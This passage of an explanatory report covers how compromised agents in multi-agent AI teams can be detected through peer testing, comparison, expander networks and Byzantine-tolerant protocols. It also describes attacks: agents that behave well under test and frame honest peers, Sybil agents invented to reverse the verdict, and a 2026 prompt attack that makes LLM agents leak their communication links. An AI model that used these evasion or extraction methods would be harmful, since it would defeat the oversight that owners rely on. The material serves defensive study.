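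Step 4 is hard for an arbitrary test plan. Fujiwara and Kinoshita (1978), in *On the Computational Complexity of System Diagnosis*, showed that finding a smallest consistent set is in the same class as the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. But t-diagnosable plans have extra structure, which Dahbura and Masson (1984), in *An O(n^2.5) Fault Identification Algorithm for Diagnosable Systems*, used to find the compromised agents in a number of steps that grows as n^2.5, so doubling the number of agents multiplies the work by less than six. *Fault Identification in System-Level Diagnosis* (2002) lowered this to n²√t / log n. For teams of tens or hundreds of agents, the tests are likely to take far more work than the decoding.

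### Finding one culprit at a time

Locating every compromised agent from a single round of tests takes at least n × t tests, where n is the number of agents and t is the maximum number that may be compromised. Preparata and colleagues found that far fewer tests are enough if each round only has to locate one compromised agent, which is repaired before the next round.

With five agents and t = 2, a single loop of five tests is enough to locate at least one compromised agent. Let each agent test only the next one, and let C and D be compromised again. E vouches for A, A vouches for B, and B accuses C. If B were compromised, A and E would be too, exceeding the limit of two. So B is honest and C is compromised. D's status is still unknown because only C tests it. Once C has been repaired, its test of D will be reliable.

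A larger loop needs at least (m + 1)² + 1 agents if t = 2m, and m + 1 more than that if t = 2m + 1. A loop of 101 agents can therefore handle 18 compromised agents using 101 tests per round, whereas identifying all 18 at once would take at least 1,818 tests.

Finding and repairing agents in rounds can be slow, since each round may expose only one compromised agent. Araki and Shibata (2003), in *(t, k)-Diagnosable System*, studied plans that guarantee finding at least k compromised agents per round, which reduces the number of rounds by a factor of about k. Repairs must also remove the cause of the compromise, because an agent that restarts with the same malicious document in its input will be compromised again.

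### Choosing each test after seeing the last result

A reader can also save tests by choosing them as it goes. Wildon (2009), in *Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences*, described a strategy that identifies everyone with at most n + t − 1 tests, and proved that no strategy can guarantee fewer. It assumes that any agent can test any other:

1. Pick a candidate and ask other agents about it, one by one. If t of them vouch for it, it is honest, because otherwise t + 1 agents would be compromised.
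2. If its accusers come to outnumber its supporters, set aside the candidate and everyone asked so far. At least half of them are compromised. Lower t by the number of accusers and start again with the remaining agents.
3. Once an honest agent turns up, use it to identify everybody else.

In the five-agent example, suppose C and D are compromised and A is the candidate. B vouches for A, but C and D accuse it. At least two of these four agents must be compromised, and two is the limit, so E must be honest. E reports that A is honest, which shows that C and D lied, and one more question to E clears B. This takes five tests, one below the maximum of six. Compromised agents delay this strategy most by telling the truth. If C had truthfully vouched for A, the reader would have needed all six tests.

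The strategy saves more tests as the group grows. With 100 agents, up to 49 of them compromised, it needs at most 148 tests, while a plan fixed in advance needs at least 4,900.

Finding one honest agent often takes fewer tests than finding one compromised agent. Wildon (2014), in *Searching for knights and spies*, showed that finding an honest agent takes 2t − B(t) tests in the worst case, where B(t) is the number of ones when t is written in binary. Finding a compromised agent takes n − 1, even when one is known to exist. With 100 agents and t = 10, it takes 18 tests to find an honest agent, 99 to find a compromised one, and 109 to determine every agent's status. An owner who only needs a reliable agent to redo the work can stop after 18 tests.

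### Doing without a central reader

An honest agent that diagnoses the others itself has an advantage over a central reader, because it knows its own tests are right. If it could test every other agent, it would need no fault bound. Usually it tests only a few and has to learn about the rest from others.

Thulasiraman and Su's *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors* describes an algorithm, NEW_SELF, in which each agent accepts reports from a neighbour only after testing that neighbour and finding it honest. Reports therefore travel only along chains of honest agents. With a fixed test plan and up to t compromised agents, every agent needs t + 1 testers, one more than with a central reader, so that at least one tester is honest.

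A later algorithm, Adaptive DSD, removes the limit on the number of compromised agents. Each honest agent tests the others in order around a ring until it finds another honest agent. If C and D are compromised, B tests C, D and E and then stops, E tests A, and A tests B. Each honest agent then copies the results of the next honest agent, so A and E soon learn about C and D. This works only if agents are free to test whoever comes next, and *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) notes that this line of work assumes a fully connected system. Adaptive DSD also helps only the honest agents. An owner who asks all five agents for their conclusions will get conflicting answers and again needs an honest majority.

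Butler and Rosen, in *Properties of c-Correctability in Self-Diagnosing Systems*, propose an even simpler scheme that needs no decoding. An agent stays off while at least d running agents accuse it. With d = 1 and the reports in the table, no agent accuses B, so B stays on and its accusations keep C and D off. No running agent then accuses A or E, so they run too. The scheme can fail if B and D are compromised and accuse every honest agent they test. If A, C and E go off first, no running agent accuses B or D, and the group settles with only its compromised members running. A central reader would have identified B and D from the same reports.

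### Giving two agents the same task

In the PMC model, agents have to be able to judge one another's work. In comparison models, two agents instead receive the same task, and someone checks whether their answers match. Thulasiraman and Su give the usual assumptions that two honest agents always agree, an honest and a compromised agent always disagree, and two compromised agents may agree or disagree.

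A mismatch shows only that at least one of the two agents is compromised, so it is less informative than an accusation by an honest tester. Giving the same task to more agents makes up for this. If all five agents add up the same regional figures and at most two are compromised, at least three totals will match, and the reader can identify any agent whose total differs. The method still requires 2t + 1 agents, because t + 1 colluders could agree on the same wrong total and outvote the rest.

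In some versions, one of the agents compares the results, and its verdict can't be relied on if that agent is compromised. According to *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model*, Sengupta and Dahbura found an efficient decoding method for that case too. AI teams can often avoid the problem by having an ordinary program compare two totals.

This makes comparison the most practical of these methods for AI agents. Copying a task is easy, and neither agent has to understand how the other works. But comparison works much better for tasks like C's total, where answers can be checked for an exact match, than for tasks like D's summary, which two honest agents will write differently. Comparison also reveals only what shows in the answers, so an agent that adds correctly but leaks a password will match the honest agents every time. Duplicating every task multiplies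 the cost, so an owner may want to duplicate only some, in which case the agents must not be able to tell which ones.

### Agents that misbehave only some of the time

All the guarantees so far assume that a compromised agent fails every honest test. An agent that behaves well during tests breaks that assumption, which can have worse consequences than leaving that agent undetected.

In the earlier example, five agents each test the next two. Suppose A and E are compromised but behave perfectly under test, and both accuse B, which no other agent tests. C and D vouch for A and E, and every other report is also favourable. The only set of at most two culprits that fits these reports is B alone, which is honest. If A and E had failed their tests, as compromised agents do in the PMC model, D would have accused them both and B would not have been blamed.

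Intermittent hardware faults, such as loose connections, pose a milder form of this problem. *A fault identification algorithm for tI-diagnosable systems* presents a method for test plans designed to handle such faults. Every unit the method identifies is faulty, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of tests. If the results are consistent with permanent faults, it identifies all the units that would explain them. Otherwise, it may miss some faulty units. With two compromised agents, the five-agent plan cannot guarantee even that every agent it identifies is compromised, because two testers are enough to frame B.

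## Can most compromised agents be found when each agent checks only a few others?

Locating every compromised agent with a fixed test plan takes at least n × t tests, because each agent needs t testers. If a constant share of the agents is compromised, t grows in proportion to n, so the number of tests grows with the square of n. If 10 percent of 1,000 agents are compromised, each agent needs 100 testers, for a total of 100,000 tests. With 10,000 agents and the same share compromised, each agent needs 1,000 testers, for a total of 10 million tests.

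Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2020), in *Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks*, showed that if a few agents can be left unclassified, each agent in a suitable network needs only a fixed number of neighbours, however many agents there are. They kept the rules of the PMC model but, instead of a specific fault bound, assumed only that honest agents outnumber compromised ones.

### Groups of agents that vouch for each other

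Linked agents test each other, and the reader works through the reports as follows:

1. Join two linked agents if each reports that the other is honest.
2. Sort the agents into groups, so that two agents share a group if a chain of joins connects them.
3. If one group contains more than half of all agents, accept its members as honest.
4. Mark every outside agent that has a neighbour in this group as compromised.
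5. Leave the remaining agents unclassified.

Every group is either all honest or all compromised, because an agent that vouches for a compromised one must be compromised too. Compromised agents are in the minority, so a group that contains more than half the network must be honest. Step 4 works because an honest neighbour would have joined the group.

Here ten agents have three neighbours each. Two links that are not drawn connect 5 to 6 and 10 to 1.

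```
  1 --- 2 --- 3 --- 4 --- 5
  |     |     |     |     |
  6 --- 7 --- 8 --- 9 --- 10
```

Suppose 2, 6 and 10 are compromised and accuse everyone they test. Agents 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 vouch for one another along six links, which join them into one group. The group contains more than half of the ten agents, so the reader accepts its members as honest and marks 2, 6 and 10 as compromised. The result would be the same if 2 had vouched for 3, because 3 would not have vouched for 2.

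Agent 1 stays unclassified because all three of its neighbours are compromised. It could be an honest agent that they falsely accused, or a fourth compromised agent. Honest agents would be in the majority either way.

### Why the links must be well spread

The method needs most of the honest agents to end up in one group. Linked honest agents always vouch for each other, so they end up in separate groups only where compromised agents cut them off. The network therefore has to be hard to cut up. An expander is a sparse graph in which every moderately sized group has many neighbours outside it. Alon and colleagues call a network of n agents a δ-good expander, for some δ below 1/8, if it meets two conditions:

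- Any group of at most 2δn agents has more neighbours outside the group than members.
- Any group of at least δn agents has a link to any group of at least n/4 agents.

They proved that in such a network, with any honest majority, the reports determine the status of all but fewer than δn agents. If more than (1/2 + δ)n agents are honest, the five steps above are enough, and the work grows in proportion to the number of links.

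In a network of 10,000 agents, 5,600 of them honest, with δ = 0.05, the largest honest group must have at least 5,100 members, which is more than half the network. If it had fewer, the honest groups could be sorted into two sets of at least 500 agents each, with no link between the sets. But the larger set would have at least 2,800 agents, more than a quarter of the network, so the second condition guarantees a link, which is a contradiction. By the same condition, fewer than 500 agents are neither in the largest honest group nor next to it, so the reader can classify more than 9,500.

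Ramanujan graphs, a family of exceptionally good expanders, meet both conditions for δ = 0.05 once each agent has 240 neighbours. To identify all 4,400 compromised agents exactly, each agent would need at least 4,400 testers.

The 2020 theorem shows that in a Ramanujan graph where each agent has d neighbours, with d at least 100, at most 32/d honest agents remain unclassified for every compromised agent. At most a fraction 32/d of the compromised agents remain unclassified. The fast method needs the honest share of agents to be above (1 + 12/d)/2, which is 56 percent for d = 100 and 50.6 percent for d = 1,000.

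No method can classify every agent. An attacker can pick two agents that are not neighbours, compromise one of them and all the neighbours of both, and have every compromised agent accuse everyone. The reader then can't tell which of the two is honest. This takes at most 2d + 1 compromised agents per pair. With 4,400 compromised agents and d = 240, an attacker can hide at least nine agents of each type this way, while the theorem allows up to 586. *Fully-Distributed Byzantine Agreement in Sparse Networks* (2024) describes a similar effect among agents trying to agree on a value, where t compromised agents can cut off on the order of t/d honest ones.

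The theorem does not apply to small teams, since an agent in a team of 50 cannot have 100 neighbours. In *MeshHeal* (2026), only direct neighbours review each language-model agent's outputs. With 576 agents, the network has 0.88 percent of all possible links, or about five per agent. A reader could still run the five steps on such a network, and any group containing more than half the agents would be honest, but the theorem does not guarantee that such a group will form.

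The requirements are much weaker if few agents are compromised. For 1,000 agents of which 5 percent are compromised, Alon and colleagues require only that every group of 50 agents have at least one link to every group of 850 others. The reader can then find at least 900 of the 950 honest agents.

### When the honest majority is very small

When only a bare majority of agents are honest, the reports may produce two large groups, each slightly smaller than half the network. In a good expander, some links must run between them. The groups would have merged if both were honest, so one is honest and the other is compromised.

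To tell which, the reader uses the smaller groups. No two honest groups can be linked, so the honest agents must form a collection of unlinked groups that makes up more than half the network. The reader looks for the largest such collection that includes one of the big groups, then the largest that includes the other.

Only one of the two collections can contain more than half of the n agents. Any small groups that belong to both collections have more outside neighbours than members, and those neighbours belong to neither collection. The agents in both collections are therefore outnumbered by those in neither, so the sizes of the two collections add up to at most n.

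Finding the largest collection of unlinked groups can be very slow. Alon and colleagues proved that deciding whether any honest majority fits the reports is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The problem remains NP-hard on expanders, and even when the largest set of agents that could all be honest is guaranteed to be clearly above or clearly below half. Their proof uses two large groups whose members vouch for one another, and a third set of agents who accuse all their neighbours. Whether one of the large groups can reach a majority depends on how many unlinked agents it can add from the third set, and finding that number is a known hard problem. A team of 30 agents has at most about a billion combinations, so a computer can try them all.

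### Without an honest majority

If honest agents are not in the majority, someone reading the agents' reports on each other cannot be certain that any particular agent is honest. Suppose 40 of 100 agents are honest, and 40 of the compromised agents imitate them. Each set of 40 vouches for its own members and accuses everyone else, and the remaining 20 agents accuse everybody. The reports would be the same if the two sets swapped roles. No agent is honest in both cases, so the reader can't be certain about any of them, even knowing that exactly 40 are honest.

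Honest agents can diagnose the network themselves even when they are a minority. Alon and colleagues describe a protocol in which, as in NEW_SELF, honest agents accept results only from neighbours they have found honest. In a Ramanujan graph where each agent has 400 neighbours and 30 percent of agents are honest, a large connected group of honest agents can correctly classify at least 90 percent of the network.

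### Networks that fall apart easily

A large honest majority isn't enough to identify compromised agents if a few of them can split the network into small pieces. In a ring of 10,000 agents, an attacker can compromise every hundredth agent, which leaves 100 chains of 99 agents each, and then compromise one whole chain. Agents within each chain vouch for one another and accuse the compromised agents at either end, who accuse both their neighbors. The compromised chain reports exactly as an honest chain would, so the reader can't tell which of the 100 chains is compromised. The reader therefore can't certify any agent as honest, even though only 199 are compromised and more than 98 percent are honest.

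The same attack works on any network that can be broken into small pieces by removing a small share of its agents. Alon and colleagues point out that this includes all large planar networks (those that can be drawn on paper without links crossing), such as grids.

In a star network, where every worker exchanges tests only with a central supervisor, two compromised agents are enough to keep one of them from being identified. Suppose the supervisor is compromised and accuses every worker, and every worker accuses the supervisor. The second compromised agent could then be any of the workers.

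These attacks depend on the attacker's choice of targets. Huang, Agarwal and Thulasiraman (1998), in *Diagnosis of Clustered Faults and Wafer Testing*, studied chips laid out in a grid, where a comparator checks each chip's results against those of its four neighbours. Their simplest rule accepts any chip in a group of three or more whose results agree. They calculated that this rule classifies almost all chips correctly even when far fewer than half work, because two faulty chips seldom give the same wrong answers. Three colluding agents could defeat the rule by deliberately giving the same wrong answers.

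### How many agents an attacker must compromise

Between good expanders and fragile rings lie most real networks. For any given network G, Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2019), in *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*, defined m(G) as the smallest number of compromised agents that can prevent the reader from certifying a single honest one. Write S(k) for the fewest agents whose removal leaves no connected piece larger than k. They proved that

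½ × min [S(k) + k] ≤ m(G) ≤ min [S(k) + k],

where the minimum is over all values of k. The upper limit comes from the attack on the ring: compromise the agents that separate the pieces, plus one whole piece. In a ring of 100, the cheapest version takes ten separators and one chain of nine, so m(G) is between 10 and 19.

The lower limit comes from a method for finding an honest agent. The reader deletes two linked agents that do not both vouch for each other, and repeats this until only favourable reports remain. It then accepts the largest remaining group as honest. Each deleted pair contains at least one compromised agent, but honest agents are deleted too.

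In the ten-agent example, the reader could delete 1 and 2, then 5 and 6, then 9 and 10. That leaves 3, 4, 7 and 8 in one group. An honest majority of ten allows at most four compromised agents, and the deletions removed at least three of them, so at most one remains. All four agents in the group must therefore be honest. They test 5 and 9 and find them honest too, and the tests run by 5 and 9 then help expose the compromised agents.

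Jin and colleagues proved that this method always finds an honest agent if the attacker has compromised at most m(G)/2 agents, even if the person using it knows neither m(G) nor how many agents are compromised. The method takes time proportional to the number of links. They conjecture that no fast method works all the way up to m(G) compromised agents.

The attacker's calculation is harder. Jin and colleagues showed that no fast method can always find a set of targets within a constant factor of the smallest possible, assuming P ≠ NP and the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about how hard it is to detect a small group with few links to the rest of a network.

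This result gives most teams little protection because it concerns the most difficult networks, while the weak point of a star network is obvious. A fast method can also find a set within a factor of about log n of the smallest. In a team of 100, an attacker who can compromise five agents has only about 75 million combinations to try. Jin and colleagues note that real auditing networks may have very low values of m(G), for example if three powerful agencies audit one another and nobody else can audit them. A network's owner can at least run the same calculation first to find its weak points.

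### One-way tests and mistaken testers

Mutual vouching requires tests in both directions, but a supervisor may check workers who cannot check it. For one-way tests, Alon and colleagues group agents connected by closed loops of favourable reports, so each group must again be all honest or all compromised. They construct directed expanders in which this method classifies most agents.

*Noisy Corruption Detection* (Alweiss, 2019) drops the assumption that honest agents never make mistakes. An honest agent now gives a wrong answer with a fixed probability each time, so the investigator repeats each question and takes the majority answer. If honest agents barely outnumber the others, the number of questions must grow as n log n, where n is the number of agents. With a clear honest majority, it needs to grow only in proportion to n, though Alweiss's general method for that case takes exponential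 time. On especially good expander networks, the investigator can accept the majority verdict of each agent's neighbours. These results assume that errors are independent, so repeating a question won't correct an agent that misunderstands a task in the same way every time.

An owner who cannot use peer reports may be able to use a limited number of trusted checks instead. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who adds fake members to a network and links them to at most b genuine ones. If the fakes make up a sizeable share of the network, the owner can find most of them with a number of checks roughly proportional to b. This again depends on expansion, because any large group of genuine members must have far more than b neighbours.

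### When any agent can test any other

Expanders matter most when the links are fixed, for instance because agents can observe only those they work with. If any agent can test any other, a few tests per agent can be enough to find every compromised one. *Fault Diagnosis in a Flash* (Beigel, Hurwood and Kahale, 1994) proves that ten rounds of testing are enough if fewer than half the agents are compromised, and four if at most 3 percent are. Each agent takes part in only one pairing per round, and the pairings depend on the results of earlier rounds.

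A small panel can also test every agent in a single round if the owner accepts a small risk of error. *Reliable Fault Diagnosis with Few Tests* (Pelc and Upfal, 1998) analysed this for agents that fail independently. If each agent has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, a panel of 11 has a compromised majority about three times in 10,000. When most of the panel is not compromised, its majority verdict is right for every agent. For 10,000 agents this takes about 110,000 tests instead of 10 million. If each agent's chance of being compromised is 40 percent, the panel needs about 230 members to keep the risk near one in a thousand.

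An attacker who knows the panel of 11 in advance can control every verdict by compromising six of its members. The owner can prevent this by drawing the panel at random after the attacker has chosen its targets.

Pelc and Upfal also proved that, even when faults are random, the largest number of neighbours any agent has must grow at least as fast as log n to classify everyone reliably with tests fixed in advance. Otherwise, in a large enough network, some agent will have only compromised neighbours by chance. With five neighbours each and 10 percent of agents compromised, this happens to about one agent in 100,000.

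## What goes wrong when the map of the network is incomplete or partly false?

The mutual-vouching method of Alon and colleagues assumes that the reader knows which agents exist and which of them test each other. A map can omit real links, list links that do not exist, or list agents that do not exist, and the damage differs greatly. Take the same ten agents as before, with 5 also linked to 6 and 10 to 1:

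```
  1 --- 2 --- 3 --- 4 --- 5
  |     |     |     |     |
  6 --- 7 --- 8 --- 9 --- 10
```

Agents 2, 6 and 10 are again compromised and accuse everyone they test. With a correct map, the reader accepts the majority group of agents 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 as honest and leaves only agent 1 unclassified.

### Missing links

Suppose the reader doesn't know about the links 3–8 and 4–9 and never sees their reports. The group of six splits into {3, 4, 5} and {7, 8, 9}. Neither group has more than five members, so the reader certifies nobody.

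An incomplete map leaves the reader with less information but does not introduce errors. Each missing report only adds to the explanations that fit the remaining reports. The true explanation is still among them, so anything the reader can prove from the map is true. In this example, a slower search can even make up for the lost information. Agents 2, 6 and 10 are each linked to both groups of three and have accused members of both, so neither group can reach a majority of six without the other. Both groups must therefore be honest. This reasoning requires the true number of agents, because an honest majority among all ten does not guarantee one among the seven or eight on a map.

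A method that picks the smallest set of compromised agents that could explain the accusations has no such protection. In the plan where five agents each test the next two, suppose A and B are compromised, A vouches for B, and the reader never receives E's report on B. The reader can then explain every accusation by assuming that only A is compromised, and so wrongly clears B.

An unlisted link can also let an agent receive a message it shouldn't. If the map omits a link between A and C in the ring, A receives the random number that C sends in Renault and Tomala's protocol and can forge B's answer.

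### Invented links

Now suppose the map wrongly shows a link between 1 and 3. The method marks every outsider with a neighbour in the honest group as compromised, so it marks agent 1, which is honest. To fix this, the method should mark an agent only if a member of the group has accused it. Agent 3 never tested agent 1 and, being honest, will not claim that it did.

With that rule, invented links cannot make the reader certify the wrong group. Two compromised agents can pretend to test and vouch for each other, but this only joins one compromised group to another, and all the compromised agents together are still a minority.

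Links that exist only on the map do more harm to guarantees that depend on the network's shape. If an outdated design document shows a link between P and R in the two triangles, the network looks 2-vertex-connected and Tomala's theorem seems to apply, but it doesn't, because all messages between the triangles still pass through M.

### Invented agents

Suppose that 2, 6 and 10 mount a Sybil attack by inventing some agents, which all vouch for one another and for their three creators. The real honest group still has six members, but the total that the reader counts goes up:

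| Invented agents | Apparent total | Honest group | Compromised group | Group accepted as honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 4 | the honest one |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 5 | neither |
| 4 | 14 | 6 | 7 | neither |
| 5 | 15 | 6 | 8 | the compromised one |

Two invented agents on the map are enough to stop the method from working, and five are enough to reverse its result. With five, the reader marks agents 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as compromised because the group it trusts accuses them.

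If the reader knows there are only ten agents, it can tell that something is wrong because it sees two groups with more than five members each, but it can't tell which group to believe. A list of the ten real names would solve the problem, provided that no agent can answer under a name that isn't its own.

Part of the method still works without a list, because each group is either all honest or all compromised, counting the invented agents as compromised. An owner who has independently confirmed that agent 4 is honest can trust its whole group, however many agents the attacker has invented.

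### Drawing the map despite liars

Agents that know only their neighbours can pool their knowledge by passing around lists of neighbours. A compromised agent can lie in its own list and alter the lists it passes on. In *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, Nesterenko and Tixeuil worked out how well connected a network must be for honest agents to cope with this. Their agents have no digital signatures, don't know how many agents there are, and have no guarantee that a message will arrive by any deadline. They do know the fault bound t and can tell which neighbour passed them a message.

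Noticing a lie takes a network that is (t + 1)-vertex-connected. Recovering the map takes one that is (2t + 1)-vertex-connected.

With one compromised agent, the two triangles fail even the weaker condition, because M can tell P and Q anything about the agents on its far side. The ring meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Suppose A hears through B that C's neighbours are B and D, and through E that a sixth agent, F, stands between C and D. A knows that some agent has lied, but it would receive the same messages in a ring of five with E compromised as in a ring of six with B compromised.

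Nesterenko and Tixeuil wrote a program for each task. Detector, which notices lies, works like this:

1. Every agent sends its list of neighbours to all its neighbours.
2. An agent that receives somebody's list for the first time stores it and passes it on.
3. It raises an alarm if a second version of a list differs from the first, or if one agent lists another that does not list it back.
4. It also raises an alarm if its map shows fewer than t + 1 separate routes between two agents whose lists it has. To avoid false alarms while the map is unfinished, it treats all agents whose lists have not yet arrived as linked to one another.

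Step 4 exposes invented agents. Only compromised agents supply information about them, so every route from a real agent to an invented one runs through a compromised agent, and there can be at most t separate routes. If C in the ring invents F and lists it as a neighbour, A finds one route to F where there should be two. If C says that D is also F's neighbour, D's own list contradicts this.

This defence doesn't need a list of names, but somebody has to guarantee that the real network is well enough connected. Detector would raise the alarm in a network where an honest agent has only one neighbour, even if no agent is lying.

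Explorer, the program that recovers the map, adds to each message a record of the agents it has passed through. An agent accepts a list once it has arrived by t + 1 routes that share no intermediate agent, because at least one of those routes must be free of liars. The agent then sends the list out again with an empty record, so its neighbours don't have to trace it back to its author. Explorer sends more data than Detector, with the amount growing as n⁴ rather than δn³, where δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. Nesterenko and Tixeuil suggest running Detector normally and switching to Explorer when Detector raises an alarm.

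Some links stay uncertain no matter what program the agents run. If two compromised agents both deny the link between them, no other agent can establish that it exists. When the agents must finish the map without stopping at an alarm, one compromised agent is enough to put a link in doubt, because the others can't tell whether one end is denying a real link or the other is inventing one.

Neither program is required to identify which agent is lying. Nesterenko and Tixeuil believe that agents could find the inconsistent agents by comparing their finished maps, but the two researchers do not work out how.

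Explorer's map would suit the mutual-vouching method well because it is correct about every link between two honest agents, and those links connect the honest group. But Explorer needs each agent to have many neighbours. The ten agents have three neighbours each, so they can recover their map only if at most one of them lies, whereas the reader found three liars with a correct map. In a network of 10,000 agents with 240 neighbours each, the agents can be sure of recovering the map only if there are at most 119 liars. Given the map, the reader could classify nearly every agent even with 4,400 compromised. The agents in a sparse network therefore generally can't be relied on to recover the map needed to diagnose them, and the owner has to supply it.

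### Getting a report across an unmapped network

Often an agent only needs a way to get a report to the others, not the map itself. *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially Connected Networks* (Bonomi, Decouchant and colleagues, 2021) builds on a 1982 algorithm by Danny Dolev that floods an unknown network with copies of a message. A receiver accepts the message after it has arrived by t + 1 separate routes, where t is the maximum number of faulty agents. This is certain to happen if the network is (2t + 1)-vertex-connected, the same condition as when the map is known. The agents must still know t and the names of all participants, which rules out invented agents.

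With flooding, the number of message copies can grow as fast as the factorial of the number of agents. In simulations with 31 agents, 4 of them compromised, Bonomi and colleagues cut either the data sent by 25 percent or the delay by half, but they did not improve the worst case.

*Partition Detection in Byzantine Networks* (2024) notes that agents can reach agreement under weaker conditions if each must tell all its neighbours the same thing. The same restriction let D identify the compromised agent in the ring.

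Sparse networks can tolerate more compromised agents if those agents are far apart. On a grid where each agent has at most four neighbours, two compromised agents anywhere can be enough to defeat the methods above, however large the grid. *On Byzantine Broadcast in Loosely Connected Networks* (Maurer and Tixeuil, 2012) describes a method in which an agent accepts a message from a neighbour only after another nearby agent, which has already accepted the same message, confirms it by a route that avoids that neighbour. A compromised agent therefore needs a second one nearby to spread a false message. If confirmations travel at most H steps and any two compromised agents are at least H + 2 steps apart, no honest agent accepts a false message.

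On a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up, every honest agent also accepts the true message if notices travel two steps and compromised agents are a distance of five apart. No agent needs to know anything about the wider network. The method suits random breakdowns, but an attacker who can choose two neighbouring agents to compromise defeats it.

### How far each agent can see

An agent may know only its neighbours, the whole network, or anything in between. *Joining Local Knowledge to Communicate Reliably* (Pagourtzis, Panagiotakos and Sakavalas, 2017) gives exact conditions for reliable communication at every level of partial knowledge. In its model, each agent knows some part of the network around it. Instead of a single limit on the number of compromised agents, the model uses a list of the sets of agents that could be compromised together, and each agent knows that list only for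 the part of the network it can see.

In this example, U wants to send Z a yes or a no:

```
          V
        /   \
       /     Y
      /     / \
     U --- W   Z
      \       /
       \     /
        \   /
          X
```

At most one of V, W and X is compromised, and everyone knows that U, Y and Z are honest. U sends "yes", but V changes it to "no". Y receives "no" from V and "yes" from W, and passes both on to Z. Z also receives "yes" from X.

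Suppose every agent sees only its neighbours. Y knows that V or W may be compromised, but not both. Z knows that X may be compromised. When they combine their knowledge, they cannot rule out that W and X are both compromised, because no agent sees both. In that case V would be honest and the answer would be "no", so Z cannot safely decide. If Z can see two steps away, it knows that W and X are never compromised together. Z then accepts "yes", because two independent agents have reported it.

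Pagourtzis and colleagues define the combination exactly. Suppose one agent sees the set A and thinks that any set in the list E could be compromised, and another sees B and has the list F. Their joint list is

E ⊕ F = {Z₁ ∪ Z₂ : Z₁ in E, Z₂ in F, and Z₁ ∩ B = Z₂ ∩ A}.

They combine each suspicion on one list with each suspicion on the other, as long as the two suspicions agree about the agents visible to both list holders. In the example, Y's list is nobody, V, or W, and Z's is nobody or X. The joint list has six entries: nobody, V, W, X, V with X, and W with X. The last two are impossible, but neither Y nor Z knows enough to rule them out. The joint list always includes every real possibility, but it may also include impossible ones.

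A message cannot get through safely if the agents that separate the sender from the receiver can be split into two parts as follows. One part could actually be compromised, and the agents on the receiver's side cannot rule out that the other part is compromised, even by pooling all their knowledge. In the example, V is one part, and W and X are the other. If no such split exists, a protocol can deliver the message safely.

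If agents know only their neighbours, the best protocol is simply to accept a value once a set of neighbours that cannot all be compromised has sent it. Pagourtzis and colleagues prove that exchanging local knowledge does not help in that case. It does help when agents know more of the network, but the researchers' protocol sends an amount of data that grows exponentially. For an agent team, showing each agent more of the network from the start would probably require much less communication.

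### When nobody knows how many agents there are

Honest agents must agree on what the reports were before they can act together against a culprit. Most agreement protocols use the total number of agents and the maximum number that could be compromised. *Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures* (Khanchandani and Wattenhofer, 2021) shows that agents can reach agreement without knowing either number, provided that fewer than a third of them are actually compromised.

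The agents work in rounds, and each can send a message to all the others. Every honest agent sends one in the first round. Each agent then counts the agents it has heard from, including itself, and uses that count in place of n, the total number of agents. If at least a third of the agents it counted repeat a message, at least one of the agents repeating it is honest.

With seven agents, two of them compromised, the count can come to five, six or seven:

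- An agent that has heard from seven needs three repetitions, and only two can come from compromised agents.
- An agent that has heard from six needs two, and only one can come from a compromised agent.
- An agent that has heard from five has heard from no compromised agent at all.

A compromised agent can therefore make honest agents disagree about the total by staying silent towards some of them, but it loses its vote with those agents.

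Many agreement protocols also appoint t + 1 leaders in turn, so that at least one is honest. Agents that don't know t cannot tell when to stop. In Khanchandani and Wattenhofer's protocol, agents keep a shared list of candidates and go through it until a name comes up a second time.

The protocol assumes that an agent cannot forge its identifier when it sends a message directly. A program that could send under five names would get five votes. An agent does no harm by claiming to have heard from agents that do not exist, because the protocol counts only agents that send messages directly. The protocol also needs messages to arrive on time. Khanchandani and Wattenhofer prove that without this, agents that don't know how many agents there are or how many are faulty cannot be sure of agreeing, even if they make random choices.

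Other researchers let agents start with the names of only some participants. *On the Minimal Knowledge Required for Solving Stellar Consensus* (2023) stresses that the graph of who knows of whom is separate from the graph of who can message whom. One sufficient condition is, roughly, that following introductions from any agent leads to the same core group, that this group has at least 2t + 1 honest members, and that the compromised agents do not break the paths to it. The agents still need to be told t. *Knowledge Connectivity Requirements for Solving BFT Consensus with Unknown Participants* (2024) describes a new type of knowledge graph that is sufficient even when no agent knows t.

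### Teams whose links change with the task

A map of a team of language-model agents can be wrong even if no one has lied about the links. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists systems that choose which agents take part in each query, prune links to save money, or generate a new topology for each task. *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator that builds the graph step by step while a small model predicts how accurate and costly the resulting team will be. A map from an earlier task may therefore lack current links and include links that no longer exist. The operator can avoid this by saving each graph as the generator produces it.

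Identification is harder in efficient topologies, because they leave out the spare routes it needs. In *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one topology generator gave teams of seven agents an average of nine links on general-knowledge questions. Seven agents need at least 11 links to be 3-vertex-connected, so most of these teams could not recover their own map if even one agent lied.

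When the agents belong to several companies or universities, there may be no operator with the whole map. Each participant then has to rely on what the others disclose, or infer the links from what it sees.

### Inferring the links from messages

Two attacks published in 2026 show how much an observer can infer about a network. *CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can only ask questions and read the team's final answers. The attacker writes a question that makes each agent copy the reasoning it received and pass it on, so that all the agents' reasoning ends up in the final answer. The attacker then looks for pairs of agents whose texts depend on each other. Agents that share a model and a task write similar texts even if they never communicate, so the method learns to separate this similarity from signs of actual communication. The order of the texts gives the direction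 of each link.

The attack reached an average AUC of 0.87 on teams built by three topology generators for four sets of tasks. This means it ranked a real link above a non-existent one 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

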